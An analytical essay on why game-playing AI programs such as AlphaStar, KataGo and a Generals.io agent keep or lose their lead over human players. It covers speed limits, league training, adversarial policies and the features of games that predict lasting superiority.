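Players found weaknesses in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, but nobody knows whether they could have learned to beat it regularly. It played ranked games anonymously, so opponents had little chance to prepare for it. A better test came in 2026, when a program that was no longer being updated played for two months on the public ladder of Generals.io, a simpler strategy game. The two strongest human players faced it about 300 times and stayed well behind.

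StarCraft II is a war game in which both players act continuously instead of taking turns. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Players start with a small base and a few workers, who gather the resources needed for more workers, buildings, research and soldiers. A player who loses every building loses the game. Games usually last about ten minutes.

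Spending on workers makes a player richer later but leaves them vulnerable to an early attack. As in Dota 2, players see only what is near their own units and buildings (the "fog of war"), so they send out scouts to learn what the enemy is making and choose units that can counter it. For example, soldiers that can't shoot upwards are helpless against aircraft, and anti-aircraft weapons are useless if the enemy's army stays on the ground. A player who controls each unit quickly and precisely in battle can also beat a larger army.

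### Ten wins and a live defeat

In private matches in December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and, a week later, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, both by 5–0. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the results on 24 January, ranks MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. TLO normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss because AlphaStar had learned to play only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map.

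The professionals had little opportunity to adapt. AlphaStar was a group of networks with different styles, and *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) counts 11 different networks across the ten private games and a later live one. If MaNa found a weakness in one network, the next might not have had it. AlphaStar's five straight wins against him are also a small sample, showing with 95% confidence only that these networks would win more than about 55% of their games against him.

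MaNa played the live game during the January broadcast against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map. He used a flying transport to drop a few units at the edge of its base. When AlphaStar turned its army around to defend, he picked the units up and flew them out of reach, then dropped them again once the army had left. AlphaStar kept turning its army back, which gave MaNa time to build the army that won him the game.

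Korzekwa considers three explanations for MaNa's win: the program played poorly with the camera, it had trained too little, or AlphaStar had always had obvious flaws and MaNa had now learned to exploit them. He thinks the camera and the short training mattered most. The new version had trained for seven days, about as long as the networks that played TLO. Those networks had lost 94% of their practice games against the ones that later beat MaNa.

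DeepMind's ratings count against the training explanation. The camera version scored above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, roughly level with the networks that had beaten MaNa. But the leaderboard covered only games between programs, so a high rating did not guarantee that the camera version could handle a tactic none of those programs used. MaNa probably exploited a real flaw, since the program repeated the same mistake several times in one game. His earlier defeats may not have taught him how, because he had never played this network before. DeepMind acknowledged that professionals had easily beaten older StarCraft programs by provoking similar mistakes.

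### Was AlphaStar just faster?

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won the private games through better decisions. The program averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. A few days later, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

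Korzekwa found that AlphaStar's fastest five seconds in its second game against MaNa came during the battle that probably decided the game. MaNa's fastest five seconds came early on, while he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving any orders.

Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. In their fastest five seconds of combat, the players usually acted at a rate of 200 to 350 actions a minute, and he found no clear case above 450. In every win over MaNa, AlphaStar reached almost 500, or about 40 accurate actions in five seconds. Its unrestricted view also let it fight in several places without spending actions on looking around. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a battle. I find his case more convincing than DeepMind's because it compares the two sides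 at the moments when speed decides games.

DeepMind tightened AlphaStar's limits before letting it play ranked games on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service. The program could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, according to DeepMind's second announcement, *AlphaStar* (October 2019). One action could combine selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. Camera moves also counted towards the limit, and AlphaStar could see full details of enemy units only within its camera view. TLO, who advised on the limits, said that the program felt fair to play against and no longer detected everything when he did several things at once.

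In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu (2021) argues that the comparison still favoured the program. AlphaStar could select its own units anywhere on the map and had no mouse to move. In its Protoss games it averaged 182 useful actions a minute, while its opponents averaged 154. Liu estimates that without camera moves the averages were 124 and 78. The gap is wider on this count because people spend more of their actions looking around.

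Raw speed probably mattered less by this stage, however. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that people's fastest bursts of actions on Battle.net were well above AlphaStar's. In tests against other programs, halving the action limit lowered AlphaStar's rating by only 4 Elo points. Removing the limit lowered it by about 150, perhaps because AlphaStar then used its training to refine its control of units instead of learning varied strategies. These tests don't show how much AlphaStar gained from its perfect accuracy, which no limit on the number of actions can remove.

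In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match in which Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, would play League of Legends, a team game similar to Dota 2. Grok 5 would watch a monitor through a camera and click no faster than a person. The world champions, T1, accepted. No result had appeared by early October 2026, and the match does not seem to have taken place.

### Training with programs that look for weaknesses

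Ordinary self-play is risky in a game with so many counters, because a program can cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, forgetting how to beat old ones as it learns to beat new ones. Vinyals and colleagues found this problem in StarCraft. A program that trained only against its latest version rated just 21 Elo points below one that also trained against older versions. But its win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other program.

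DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league of programs with different jobs. Each program began by imitating people, using 971,000 recorded games.

- **Main agents**, one for each race, tried to beat every other program in the league.
- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, looked for weaknesses in the main agents and didn't need to be good against anyone else.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that no program in the league could beat.

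When an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against its targets, or ran out of time, the league stored a frozen copy for the main agents to practise against. A main exploiter then restarted from the version trained to imitate human players, which encouraged it to find a different weakness.

The main agents practised most against the opponents they beat least often. If an agent beats an opponent in a fraction x of their games, its chance of being matched with that opponent is proportional to (1 − x)^p, where a larger p favours difficult opponents more strongly. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 100%, 90% and 50% of the time. Their weights are 0, 0.01 and 0.25, so the agent plays about 96% of these games against the opponent it beats only half the time. The agent therefore gets a lot of practice against a rare but effective exploit, whereas an even mix of opponents would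 give it little.

In smaller-scale tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 153 Elo points, and adding league exploiters raised it by another 131. During the full 44-day training run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents were getting harder to exploit. Researchers later tried a similar cycle of attack and repair on KataGo, but AlphaStar's league included it from the start.

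The exploiters could not try every strategy, though. AlphaStar has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a new plan may need thousands of correct actions before it pays off. A program that has learned to fight well on the ground will usually do worse when it first builds aircraft, so it may give them up before learning to use them. DeepMind therefore penalised agents for straying too far from human play. The penalty and the other uses of human data were essential. In tests, a version without any human data rated only 149, compared with 1,540 for the standard version. But using human data probably also made the exploiters more likely to find weaknesses close to ordinary human strategies than very strange ones.

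### Grandmaster, but not the best

In July 2019, players on the European server could opt in to ranked games in which they might meet AlphaStar. The final version played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. The table gives the results from Vinyals and colleagues, with my estimate of how many of the roughly 90,000 ranked European players stood above each agent.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins | Losses | Rating | Ranked players below it | Players above it |
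|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 5 | 6,275 | 99.93% | About 60 |
| Terran | 18 | 12 | 6,048 | 99.86% | About 130 |
| Zerg | 18 | 12 | 5,835 | 99.76% | About 220 |

DeepMind counts all three ratings as Grandmaster, the game's top league, which has 200 places in each region. The Zerg agent was right at the cutoff. With only 30 games per race, the win rates are also uncertain. Winning 18 of 30 games is compatible with a true win rate from about 41% to 77%.

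TLO, a professional, had lost 5–0 to the earlier networks while playing his second-choice race. His rating averaged 6,336 over his 200 most recent games, slightly above that of the Protoss agent, the best of the ladder agents. Under the game's rating formula, he would have had about a 54% chance of winning a game against that agent and an 81% chance against the Zerg agent.

AlphaStar was therefore an excellent player under these limits, but DeepMind never showed that it was superhuman. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* says that AlphaStar could not beat the world's best player. It also quotes Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher, who said AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". DeepMind, however, said it had completed the StarCraft II challenge.

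### The gaps players found

Some players worked out after a game that they had probably met AlphaStar. Its strangest habit was that it never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that people assign to sets of units. A Dutch player called Lowko became suspicious near the end of a game he won, when his opponent flew workers into his base to fight. He confirmed his suspicion by watching the replay. Players soon posted dozens of replays of such games, and Korzekwa and others who studied them noticed several gaps:

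- **Walls.** Players often put buildings across the entrance to their base to keep enemies out. AlphaStar was poor at this and sometimes shut its own units in.
- **Air armies.** It had trouble building the right units to counter an army of aircraft.
- **Late-game transitions.** It was weak at moving from its early army to the more advanced ones that decide long games, and it often stuck with a failing plan.
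- **Bait.** It chased small groups of enemies and could crowd its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed unit.

The last of these resembles the mistake MaNa exploited in January. In DeepMind's second announcement, he says he still saw weaknesses in the October version. Churchill thought it remained vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen.

None of this proves that players found an exploit. People probably posted the strangest games most often, they may have mistaken some other opponents for AlphaStar, and nobody seems to have measured how often these gaps in its play led to a loss. AlphaStar reached its rating despite the gaps, so most unprepared opponents could not fully exploit them.

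### What anonymity prevented

DeepMind kept AlphaStar's identity secret to measure how well it did against ordinary ranked play. If people had known they were facing AlphaStar, some would have tried anti-computer tactics, and the result would have reflected their skill at exploiting the program as well as its general strength.

AlphaStar was nearly exposed after 50 games at an intermediate stage of training, when players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind stopped that stage early, although AlphaStar's rating was still rising, and afterwards changed accounts regularly.

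The Battle.net trial provides almost no evidence about adaptation because players did not know when they were facing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play. A player who found a weakness had no reliable way to play the same agent again. The final agents also played only 30 games each, which would have been too few for most people to learn much even if they had known what they were facing. By contrast, everyone in OpenAI Five's public trial earlier that year knew they were playing the AI and could share methods while the trial was still running.

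We therefore can't tell whether the gaps were harmless or could have become a reliable exploit. If DeepMind had left one named agent on Battle.net for several months, its rating might have held steady, or collapsed once good players learned to bait it. I suspect it would have fallen, because MaNa needed only one game to find a mistake that an earlier version kept making. But one game against a prototype is weak evidence, and the league had trained for much longer by the time its agents played on Battle.net.

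### Two months on the Generals.io ladder

Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, but it also has fog of war and requires players to balance growth against defence. Two players each start with a base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. They spread across the map, build up armies on the squares they hold, and try to capture each other's general. They can see only the area around their own squares, but a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army.

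Each player can make only one move every half-second, and both sides' moves take effect at the same time. The agent needed about 32 milliseconds to choose a move, but it couldn't use the spare time to act more often. The limit avoids most of the argument over AlphaStar's speed, though a program still has the advantage of never getting tired or distracted.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against its current self, with no human games to imitate and no league of opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses. They deployed an average of the network over roughly its last 1,000 training steps, which they think helped it retain responses to older styles of play. The averaged network beat the latest one by an average of 65 Elo points.

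From 8 April to 8 June 2026, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and finished first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with the trial. The researchers also counted games up to 20 September against the two highest-rated humans, who play as Mithraaaa and shimatetsu. The agent beat Mithraaaa 189–67 and shimatetsu 32–18, which corresponds to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points. The result against shimatetsu is less certain, because a player with an even chance of winning each game would do at least as well in about 3% of 50-game series.

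The agent was frozen throughout. Straka and colleagues used the same network on two accounts for the whole trial and for the later games.

The paper doesn't report whether opponents knew they were playing a program, but regular opponents could easily have guessed. One account was called L_7d_gae90_30k_ema, which looks like the label of a machine-learning experiment. The other, Average Joe, had already hosted earlier versions of the agent. Every game was available as a public replay, so anyone could study how the agent played. Mithraaaa, who played it 256 times, had far more opportunity to learn its habits than anyone who met AlphaStar.

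The published results show no sign that the two best humans improved.

| Opponent | Period | Human wins | Human losses | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 8 April–8 June | 65 | 184 | 26% |
| Mithraaaa | After 8 June | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| shimatetsu | 8 April–8 June | 17 | 25 | 40% |
| shimatetsu | After 8 June | 1 | 7 | 13% |

Together they won 28% of their games during the trial and 20% afterwards. The later figure comes from only 15 games, so a modest improvement is still possible. The weekly standings don't show people catching up either. The agent led the next-best account by 2.7 points in the first week and 16.8 in the last, although a rating reset in May and changes in who was playing make those figures hard to compare.

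No one else appeared to have a dependable exploit either. None of the 21 human players who faced the agent at least ten times during the trial had a winning record, and the best won nine of 21 games. A player with a method as reliable as the cyclic attack on KataGo should have stood out, unless they found it near the end of the trial.

The trial is good evidence that strong players don't always learn to beat a frozen program by playing it repeatedly. It is weaker evidence that the agent has no serious flaw, because Generals.io has only several thousand active players and Straka and colleagues did not train an adversarial policy against their agent. KataGo's loop weakness also went unexploited for years until a program found it.

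The researchers don't report how each opponent's win rate changed within the two months, but they have released the replays, so others could check. Mithraaaa's 249 games from that period would be enough to detect a large change, such as a rise in his win rate from 18% in the first half to 34% in the second.

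## Why can a program beat every expert and still have a losing weakness?

A program that learns by self-play gets good at judging the positions its own games reach. It can badly misjudge other positions without ever losing to someone who plays normally. Even an otherwise weak opponent can win if they know how to reach one of those misjudged positions.

### Positions that self-play leaves out

Nobody can check exactly how well a program judges rare positions in Go or chess, because nobody knows the right moves, but Connect Four and Chomp are small enough for a computer to solve. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained programs on both games using AlphaZero's method and compared their moves with a solver's.

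In 60 Connect Four games against itself, the program chose a best move 78.5% of the time but made at least one mistake in every game. On 56 positions reached through random moves, the rate fell to 58.9%, though 56 positions is a small sample. The solver also ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some of the "mistakes" may have been slower winning moves.

A cleaner example is a Chomp program that received the solver's answers during training. In 60 games against itself on a 10-by-11 board, it found a winning move all 793 times one existed, but it missed the winning move in 6 of 35 randomly reached positions.

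Self-play covers so little partly because every game normally starts from the same position. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes an alternative, Go-Exploit, which starts training games from stored mid-game positions. Go-Exploit produced stronger programs than AlphaZero's method in Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go.

The search also limits which positions the program trains on. Joshi gives a chess example in which ordinary search avoids a tricky position that the network misjudges. The position never appears in the training games, so training never corrects the error.

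A gap in training can also make itself worse. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program whose training left out the end of very long games to keep their noisy positions from dominating the training data. The program also searched those positions less deeply. It often failed to convert a winning advantage, so more games reached the length limit (27–32% at the worst stage). The unreliable results of those games then made its judgement worse. This gap at least showed up in the program's own games, whereas KataGo's trouble with large loops almost never did.

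### Why more search may not help

Looking ahead helps if the search reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. If the network's evaluation is wrong for every position the search reaches, a bigger search only repeats the error.

Monte Carlo tree search scores a move by averaging the positions it examines after that move. Suppose the program examines 10,000 positions after a losing move. The network gives the program a 99% chance of winning in 9,900 of them. The other 100 are far enough ahead to show the loss, so they score 0. The average is still about 98%. With enough time, the search will concentrate on the opponent's winning reply, but the program may have to move first.

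Timbers and colleagues found an error of this kind in their Go-playing copy of AlphaZero. Their attacker kept playing until the board was almost full, then both sides passed and the attacker won. The network had rated passing as very unlikely to be the best move, so the search did not examine it until the end. When it did, the network scored passing as a certain win. In one case, more search lowered the estimated chance of winning to 23%, but passing had already collected so many visits that the program chose it anyway.

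Like the pass attack on KataGo, this exploit relied on the way computer rules score dead stones.

### A strong average with a bad worst case

The table below describes an imaginary game. A win scores +1 and a loss −1, and each entry is the row player's average result against the column player. The trickster knows one trap that works on the program but otherwise plays poorly.

| | Program | Attacking expert | Patient expert | Trickster |
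|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| Attacking expert | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Patient expert | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Trickster | +0.8 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

If one opponent in 1,000 is a trickster and the rest are experts, the program averages 0.999 × 0.9 − 0.001 × 0.8, or about 0.90. If there are no draws, it wins about 95% of its games. The value of the game is 0 because both sides have the same options, so the program's exploitability is 0.8, compared with 0.9 for each expert. The program is far better than the experts on average, but its worst case is almost as bad as theirs.

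A tournament would miss such a weakness if no entrant tried to exploit it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing against fixed opponents can even favour brittle programs, which exploit those opponents' particular flaws but remain easy to exploit themselves.

### Cycles and the spinning top

The table contains a cycle, because the program beats the experts, the experts beat the trickster, and the trickster beats the program. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why cycles are a problem for plain self-play. Self-play trains each version to beat the previous one, on the assumption that it will then also beat all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, however, each new version can beat the one before without the program ever getting better.

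Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player game in which the players have the same options and opposite interests splits into two parts. In the first, the difference between two players' ratings fully determines the result. In the second, each player's wins against some opponents cancel out its losses against others. Most real games contain both parts.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the amount of cycling among strategies, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, changes with skill. In this model, a game's strategies form a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the amount of cycling. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because players of moderate skill have many styles that counter one another. The shape narrows again near the best possible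 play because skill matters more than style there.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each player signals which strategy it is using by filling its own half of the board in a particular order. The 180 points there allow enough different orders to send about 1,000 bits. Both players then look up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of this length. Nobody would play like this, so the proof shows that long cycles exist among strategies of middling skill but provides little evidence about real opponents.

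The evidence for the narrow top comes from experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 search programs of varying strength for each of several small games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board, and found the most cycling at middling strength. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same pattern in games between people on two chess servers. *JiangJun* (2023) also finds it in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most cycling at average win rates of around 40% to 60%.

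The picture also helps explain why some developers train against a population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's league. In simulations by Czarnecki and colleagues, learners that trained against too few strategies kept cycling through the same ones. Once the population was large enough to cover the competing styles, training reached the best strategy in almost every experiment.

The adversary that Wang and colleagues used to beat KataGo lost to amateurs. They note that this fits badly with the idea that cycles are rare near the top level of play, because a program as strong as KataGo should then rarely lose to weak players. One possible explanation is that KataGo, though far stronger than any human, is still far from perfect play.

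I think the choice of players in these studies matters more, because leaving out a single player can make the top group look smaller than it is. The studies measured cycling among ordinary players and general-purpose programs, none of which had trained to beat a particular opponent. In the table above, the program ranks alone above the experts if the trickster is left out. With the trickster included, the method Czarnecki and colleagues use to group strategies puts all four players in one top group, because the only unbeatable approach is to mix their styles.

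### Adversarial policies outside Go

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) trained attackers against programs that control simulated robots in two-player sports. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. A normal blocker, trained through self-play, beat the runner 47% of the time. The attacker won 86% of the time. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

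The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, although it lost 78% of its games against the normal blocker. The adversary had been winning because the runner could see it. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so looking strange wasn't enough to win.

The attack was less reliable in simulated sumo wrestling, where an adversary that lies down loses immediately. One adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, and its opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Adversaries trained against two other wrestlers won only 62% and 45% of their games. None of the targets was superhuman, so these experiments show how an adversarial policy can work but not how common such weaknesses are in very strong programs.

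In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) developed a similar test for fighting games such as Street Fighter II. They freeze a trained fighter, then train an attacker against it until the attacker stops improving. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attackers succeeded 94% of the time even against fighters trained in a league. Unlike these fighters, AlphaStar's league also learned from human games, so the result doesn't show that AlphaStar was equally easy to exploit.

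A different attack lets the adversary take away some of the target's legal moves. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) tested this on programs trained by self-play, including one that played an enlarged version of Leduc poker. The poker program lost 0.09 units a hand under normal rules, 0.63 when moves were removed at random, and 3.00 when the adversary chose which to remove. In a smaller version of the game, more training under the same restrictions did not help another program recover. But this attack changes the rules, and even a perfect player may do badly without its best moves. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of losing moves than about hidden weaknesses in ordinary play.

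### What an attacker needs

The most important requirement is usually a target that no longer changes. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries only had to play against the target and needed no access to its network. They trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the targets had used, in about eight hours on four processor cores. Timbers and colleagues used far more computing power for Go and chess, running 68 specialised chips for a day.

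An attacker also needs some sign that it is making progress. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' attacker beat an early version of the target but failed against versions trained at least twice as long. The researchers think the attacker never won a game against these versions and so had nothing to learn from. The target must still have had plenty of weaknesses, because it could not beat Stockfish above level 5, a reduced-strength setting.

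In small games, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly, and trained attackers can find most of it. Timbers and colleagues' neural-network attackers found between 86% and 97% of it in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, but only 69% in a simplified form of hold'em against a strategy that calls every bet. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that attackers had more trouble with later versions of a Liar's Poker program than with earlier ones. That suggests self-play was making the program harder to exploit, although a better attacker might still have found a serious weakness.

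People can sometimes find a program's weaknesses without a computer's help, as visitors did when they beat OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot in 2017. But they learned to exploit KataGo's loop weakness only after another program had found it.

### Would an unpredictable or changing program be safer?

Making a program unpredictable doesn't help if every move it might choose is a mistake. The programs that Gleave and colleagues attacked already chose their actions partly at random, and they still lost.

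A good mixture of strategies can remove the weakness, but it may make the program much weaker against other opponents. Suppose a player in the imaginary game above plays like the program in 9 games out of 26, like an expert in 8 and like the trickster in 9. That player breaks even against everyone, including the experts, whom the program beats 95% of the time. Some mixing is unavoidable in poker, where cards are hidden. In chess and Go, a perfect player would never need to choose at random, so correcting the mistake is a better solution if developers can manage it.

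Retraining can also weaken a program against ordinary opponents. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to beat a normal blocker. A second runner, trained against both kinds of opponent, kept more of its skill, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose by about ten points, to 57%. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original, this time by tripping them.

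*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining a program against one type of adversary also made it substantially more resilient to adversaries trained by other methods. KataGo's nine rounds of retraining had more mixed results. The last retrained network was weaker in normal games and still lost to a new cyclic attack.

Changing a program every day makes it harder to attack only if the changes affect the weakness. KataGo's years of ordinary self-play never corrected its judgement of loops. Constant retraining can also introduce new mistakes. Gleave and colleagues point out that this is why developers of safety-critical systems normally test a version and then freeze it, even though a frozen system is easier for an attacker to study.

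## Which features of a game predict whether the program's lead survives?

No single feature of a game separates the leads that lasted from those that players overcame. How the program was tested seems to matter more, since every version that lost its lead stayed fixed while opponents practised. The evidence is limited, because only nine of the programs below both had a clear lead and faced people with some chance to adapt.

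In the table, "choices" is the rough number of legal options at a typical decision. A "guarantee" is a proven limit on how much any opponent can win on average. A lead counts as broken if someone found a repeatable way to win, even if most people still lost.

| Program | Hidden information | Choices | Search in play | Guarantee | Sides | Chance | Pace | Frozen | Human access | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
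| Deep Fritz, chess, 2006 | No | Tens | Yes | No | 2 | None | Turns | Nearly | Six weeks | Held |
| Leela odds bots, chess, 2024–26 | No | Tens | Yes | No | 2 | None | Turns | No | Two years | Held |
| KataGo, Go, 2022 | No | Hundreds | Yes | No | 2 | None | Turns | Yes | Unlimited | Broken |
| Sharp, Arimaa, 2015 | No | 17,000 | Yes | No | 2 | None | Turns | Unclear | Short match | Untested |
| Cepheus, limit poker | Yes | 3 | No | Yes | 2 | Large | Turns | Yes | Two years | Held |
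| Claudico, no-limit poker, 2015 | Yes | Thousands | Partly | No | 2 | Large | Turns | Mostly | 80,000 hands | Never led |
| Libratus, no-limit poker, 2017 | Yes | Thousands | Yes | Partial | 2 | Large | Turns | No | 120,000 hands | Held |
| Pluribus, no-limit poker, 2019 | Yes | Thousands | Yes | No | 6 | Large | Turns | Yes | 10,000 hands | Held |
| Ataraxos, Stratego, 2025 | Yes | Tens | Yes | No | 2 | Small | Turns | Unclear | 20 games | Untested |
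| OpenAI's one-on-one bot, Dota 2, 2017 | Yes | Thousands | No | No | 2 | Small | Real time | Apparently | One event | Broken |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2, 2019 | Yes | Thousands | No | No | 2 | Small | Real time | Yes | Four days | Broken by one team |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II, 2019 | Yes | 10^26 | No | No | 2 | Small | Real time | Yes | 90 anonymous games | Never clearly led |
| Generals.io agent, 2026 | Yes | Hundreds | No | No | 2 | Small | Two moves a second | Yes | Five months | Held |

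Nine programs remain after excluding the two that never had a clear lead and the two that hardly anyone could study. Of the nine, six kept their lead and three lost it.

### Open information, search and the number of choices

Hidden information makes no difference in these nine cases. Opponents overcame the program's lead in one of the three cases where both sides see everything, and in two of the six where they don't.

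Chess and Go are both two-player games with no chance or hidden information, and programs for both search ahead through possible moves. Yet chess engines have kept their lead for twenty years, while an amateur won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot. One possible reason is that a player who exploits a flaw in a chess engine's judgement often gets only a draw, as with fortresses. In Go, half-point scoring normally rules out draws, and capturing one loop of stones can outweigh everything else on the board.

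Chess may look safer than Go partly because researchers have put much more effort into attacking Go programs than chess programs. The chess attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained made no progress once its target had trained for longer, and nobody seems to have published an attack on a top chess engine on the scale of those on KataGo.

Search during play is a slightly better predictor. Opponents broke one of the five leads held by programs that search, and two of the four held by programs that don't. Tests that vary the amount of search in a single program are more informative, because everything else stays the same. More search weakened the original cyclic attack on KataGo but didn't stop it.

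All three programs with fewer than a hundred options kept their lead, while three of the other six lost theirs. This may be because a smaller choice set leaves fewer strange strategies for training to miss. But Libratus coped with thousands of bet sizes, perhaps because the best replies to bets of 1,000 and 1,050 chips are nearly the same. By contrast, two unfamiliar plans in Dota 2 may have nothing in common.

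### Equilibrium methods, chance, speed and numbers

A proven limit on exploitability protects a lead by definition, at least in a two-player zero-sum game. Cepheus is the only program in the table whose limit is tight enough to provide that protection. Aiming for an equilibrium does not guarantee it. Claudico aimed for one and lost, and four programs that used the same basic approach lost heavily to Lisý and Bowling's attack.

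Chance also protects a lead by making it harder for opponents to tell which of their ideas work. The figures for Cepheus imply a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand. A player who found a method that wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands, a professional's usual target, would need to play about 40,000 hands before the average gain was twice its standard error. That would take 200 hours at 200 hands an hour. In Go, by contrast, Pelrine could see after a few games that his loop attack worked.

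All three poker programs that had a lead kept it. But poker has hidden cards and a lot of luck, and developers design poker programs for equilibrium play, so these records can't show which of these factors explains why the leads lasted.

Players overcame two of the three leads in real-time games but only one of the six in turn-based games, although fast play might be expected to favour the machine. In the real-time games, they avoided contests of reaction time by luring away the bot's creeps in 2017 and attacking undefended buildings in 2019. Speed still affects the average result, since people did much better against the chess odds bots in slow games.

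It is impossible to judge whether the number of sides in a game helps predict if a program's lead will survive. Only Pluribus faced more than one opposing side at a time, and 10,000 hands gave the professionals little chance to learn how it played.

### A large lead protects against study, but not against exploits

A large lead is more likely to survive when people improve at the game in general. A gain of 100 Elo points would barely help the best humans against KataGo, but it would raise Mithraaaa's expected score against the Generals.io agent from 26% to 39%.

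A large lead protects a program much less against an exploit. KataGo had one of the largest leads in the table but lost to an amateur. The Generals.io agent kept one of the smallest leads for months.

### Arimaa, where people defended the lead

In Arimaa, humans started ahead and programs had to catch up. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented the game in 2002 after Deep Blue defeated Kasparov. He wanted a game that people could enjoy with an ordinary chess set but that would be hard for computers.

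In Arimaa, each player has an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits. On each turn, a player makes up to four steps, with one piece or several. Stronger pieces can push, pull or freeze weaker ones, and a piece left undefended on one of four trap squares leaves the board. A player usually wins by getting a rabbit to the far side.

*Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* (Wu, 2015) identifies two features of Arimaa that make it hard for computers. The four steps in a turn combine into about 17,000 legal moves on average, compared with about 35 in chess. The board also changes slowly and captures are hard to force, so people can plan far ahead while a program finds few tactics to calculate.

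*The Arimaa Challenge*, the official page, describes an annual contest with a prize of at least $10,000. The best program of the year had to beat three selected players over at least three games each, on a general-purpose, off-the-shelf computer. Developers therefore couldn't rely on special hardware to win, as IBM had done with Deep Blue's chess chips. The leading programs also played screening games against people before the 2015 match, which let players practise and look for weaknesses.

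| Years | Human wins | Program wins | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | 40 | 3 | 93% |
| 2009–2014 | 42 | 12 | 78% |
| 2015 | 2 | 7 | 22% |

Bomb was the program in the first five matches. Its developer, Fotland (2015), recalls that it won five computer championships and lost to the humans each time. He stopped working on it after 2005, so the human defenders of 2006 to 2008 faced a program that had barely changed, and they won 25 of 27 games. But humans had already won 15 of 16 games in the first two years, so their score could hardly have risen even if they had learned from earlier matches.

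Players did learn one trick that worked against many programs. When losing, they gave up several pieces to start a rabbit attack in one corner. Most programs scored a position by adding up separate features, so they took the pieces even though the game would end in that corner before the extra material mattered.

David Wu, who later created KataGo, changed this in his program Sharp. Let g be the chance that Sharp's own rabbit attack soon wins the game, s the chance that the opponent's does, and p the chance that Sharp wins if the game goes on. Sharp then scores the position as

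g + p(1 − g − s).

Suppose Sharp has no attack of its own, so g is 0. Taking the offered pieces might raise p to 0.95 but leave s at 0.40, for a score of 0.57. Defending might make p 0.80 and s 0.05, for a score of 0.76. Sharp would defend, whereas a program that maximized only p would take the pieces.

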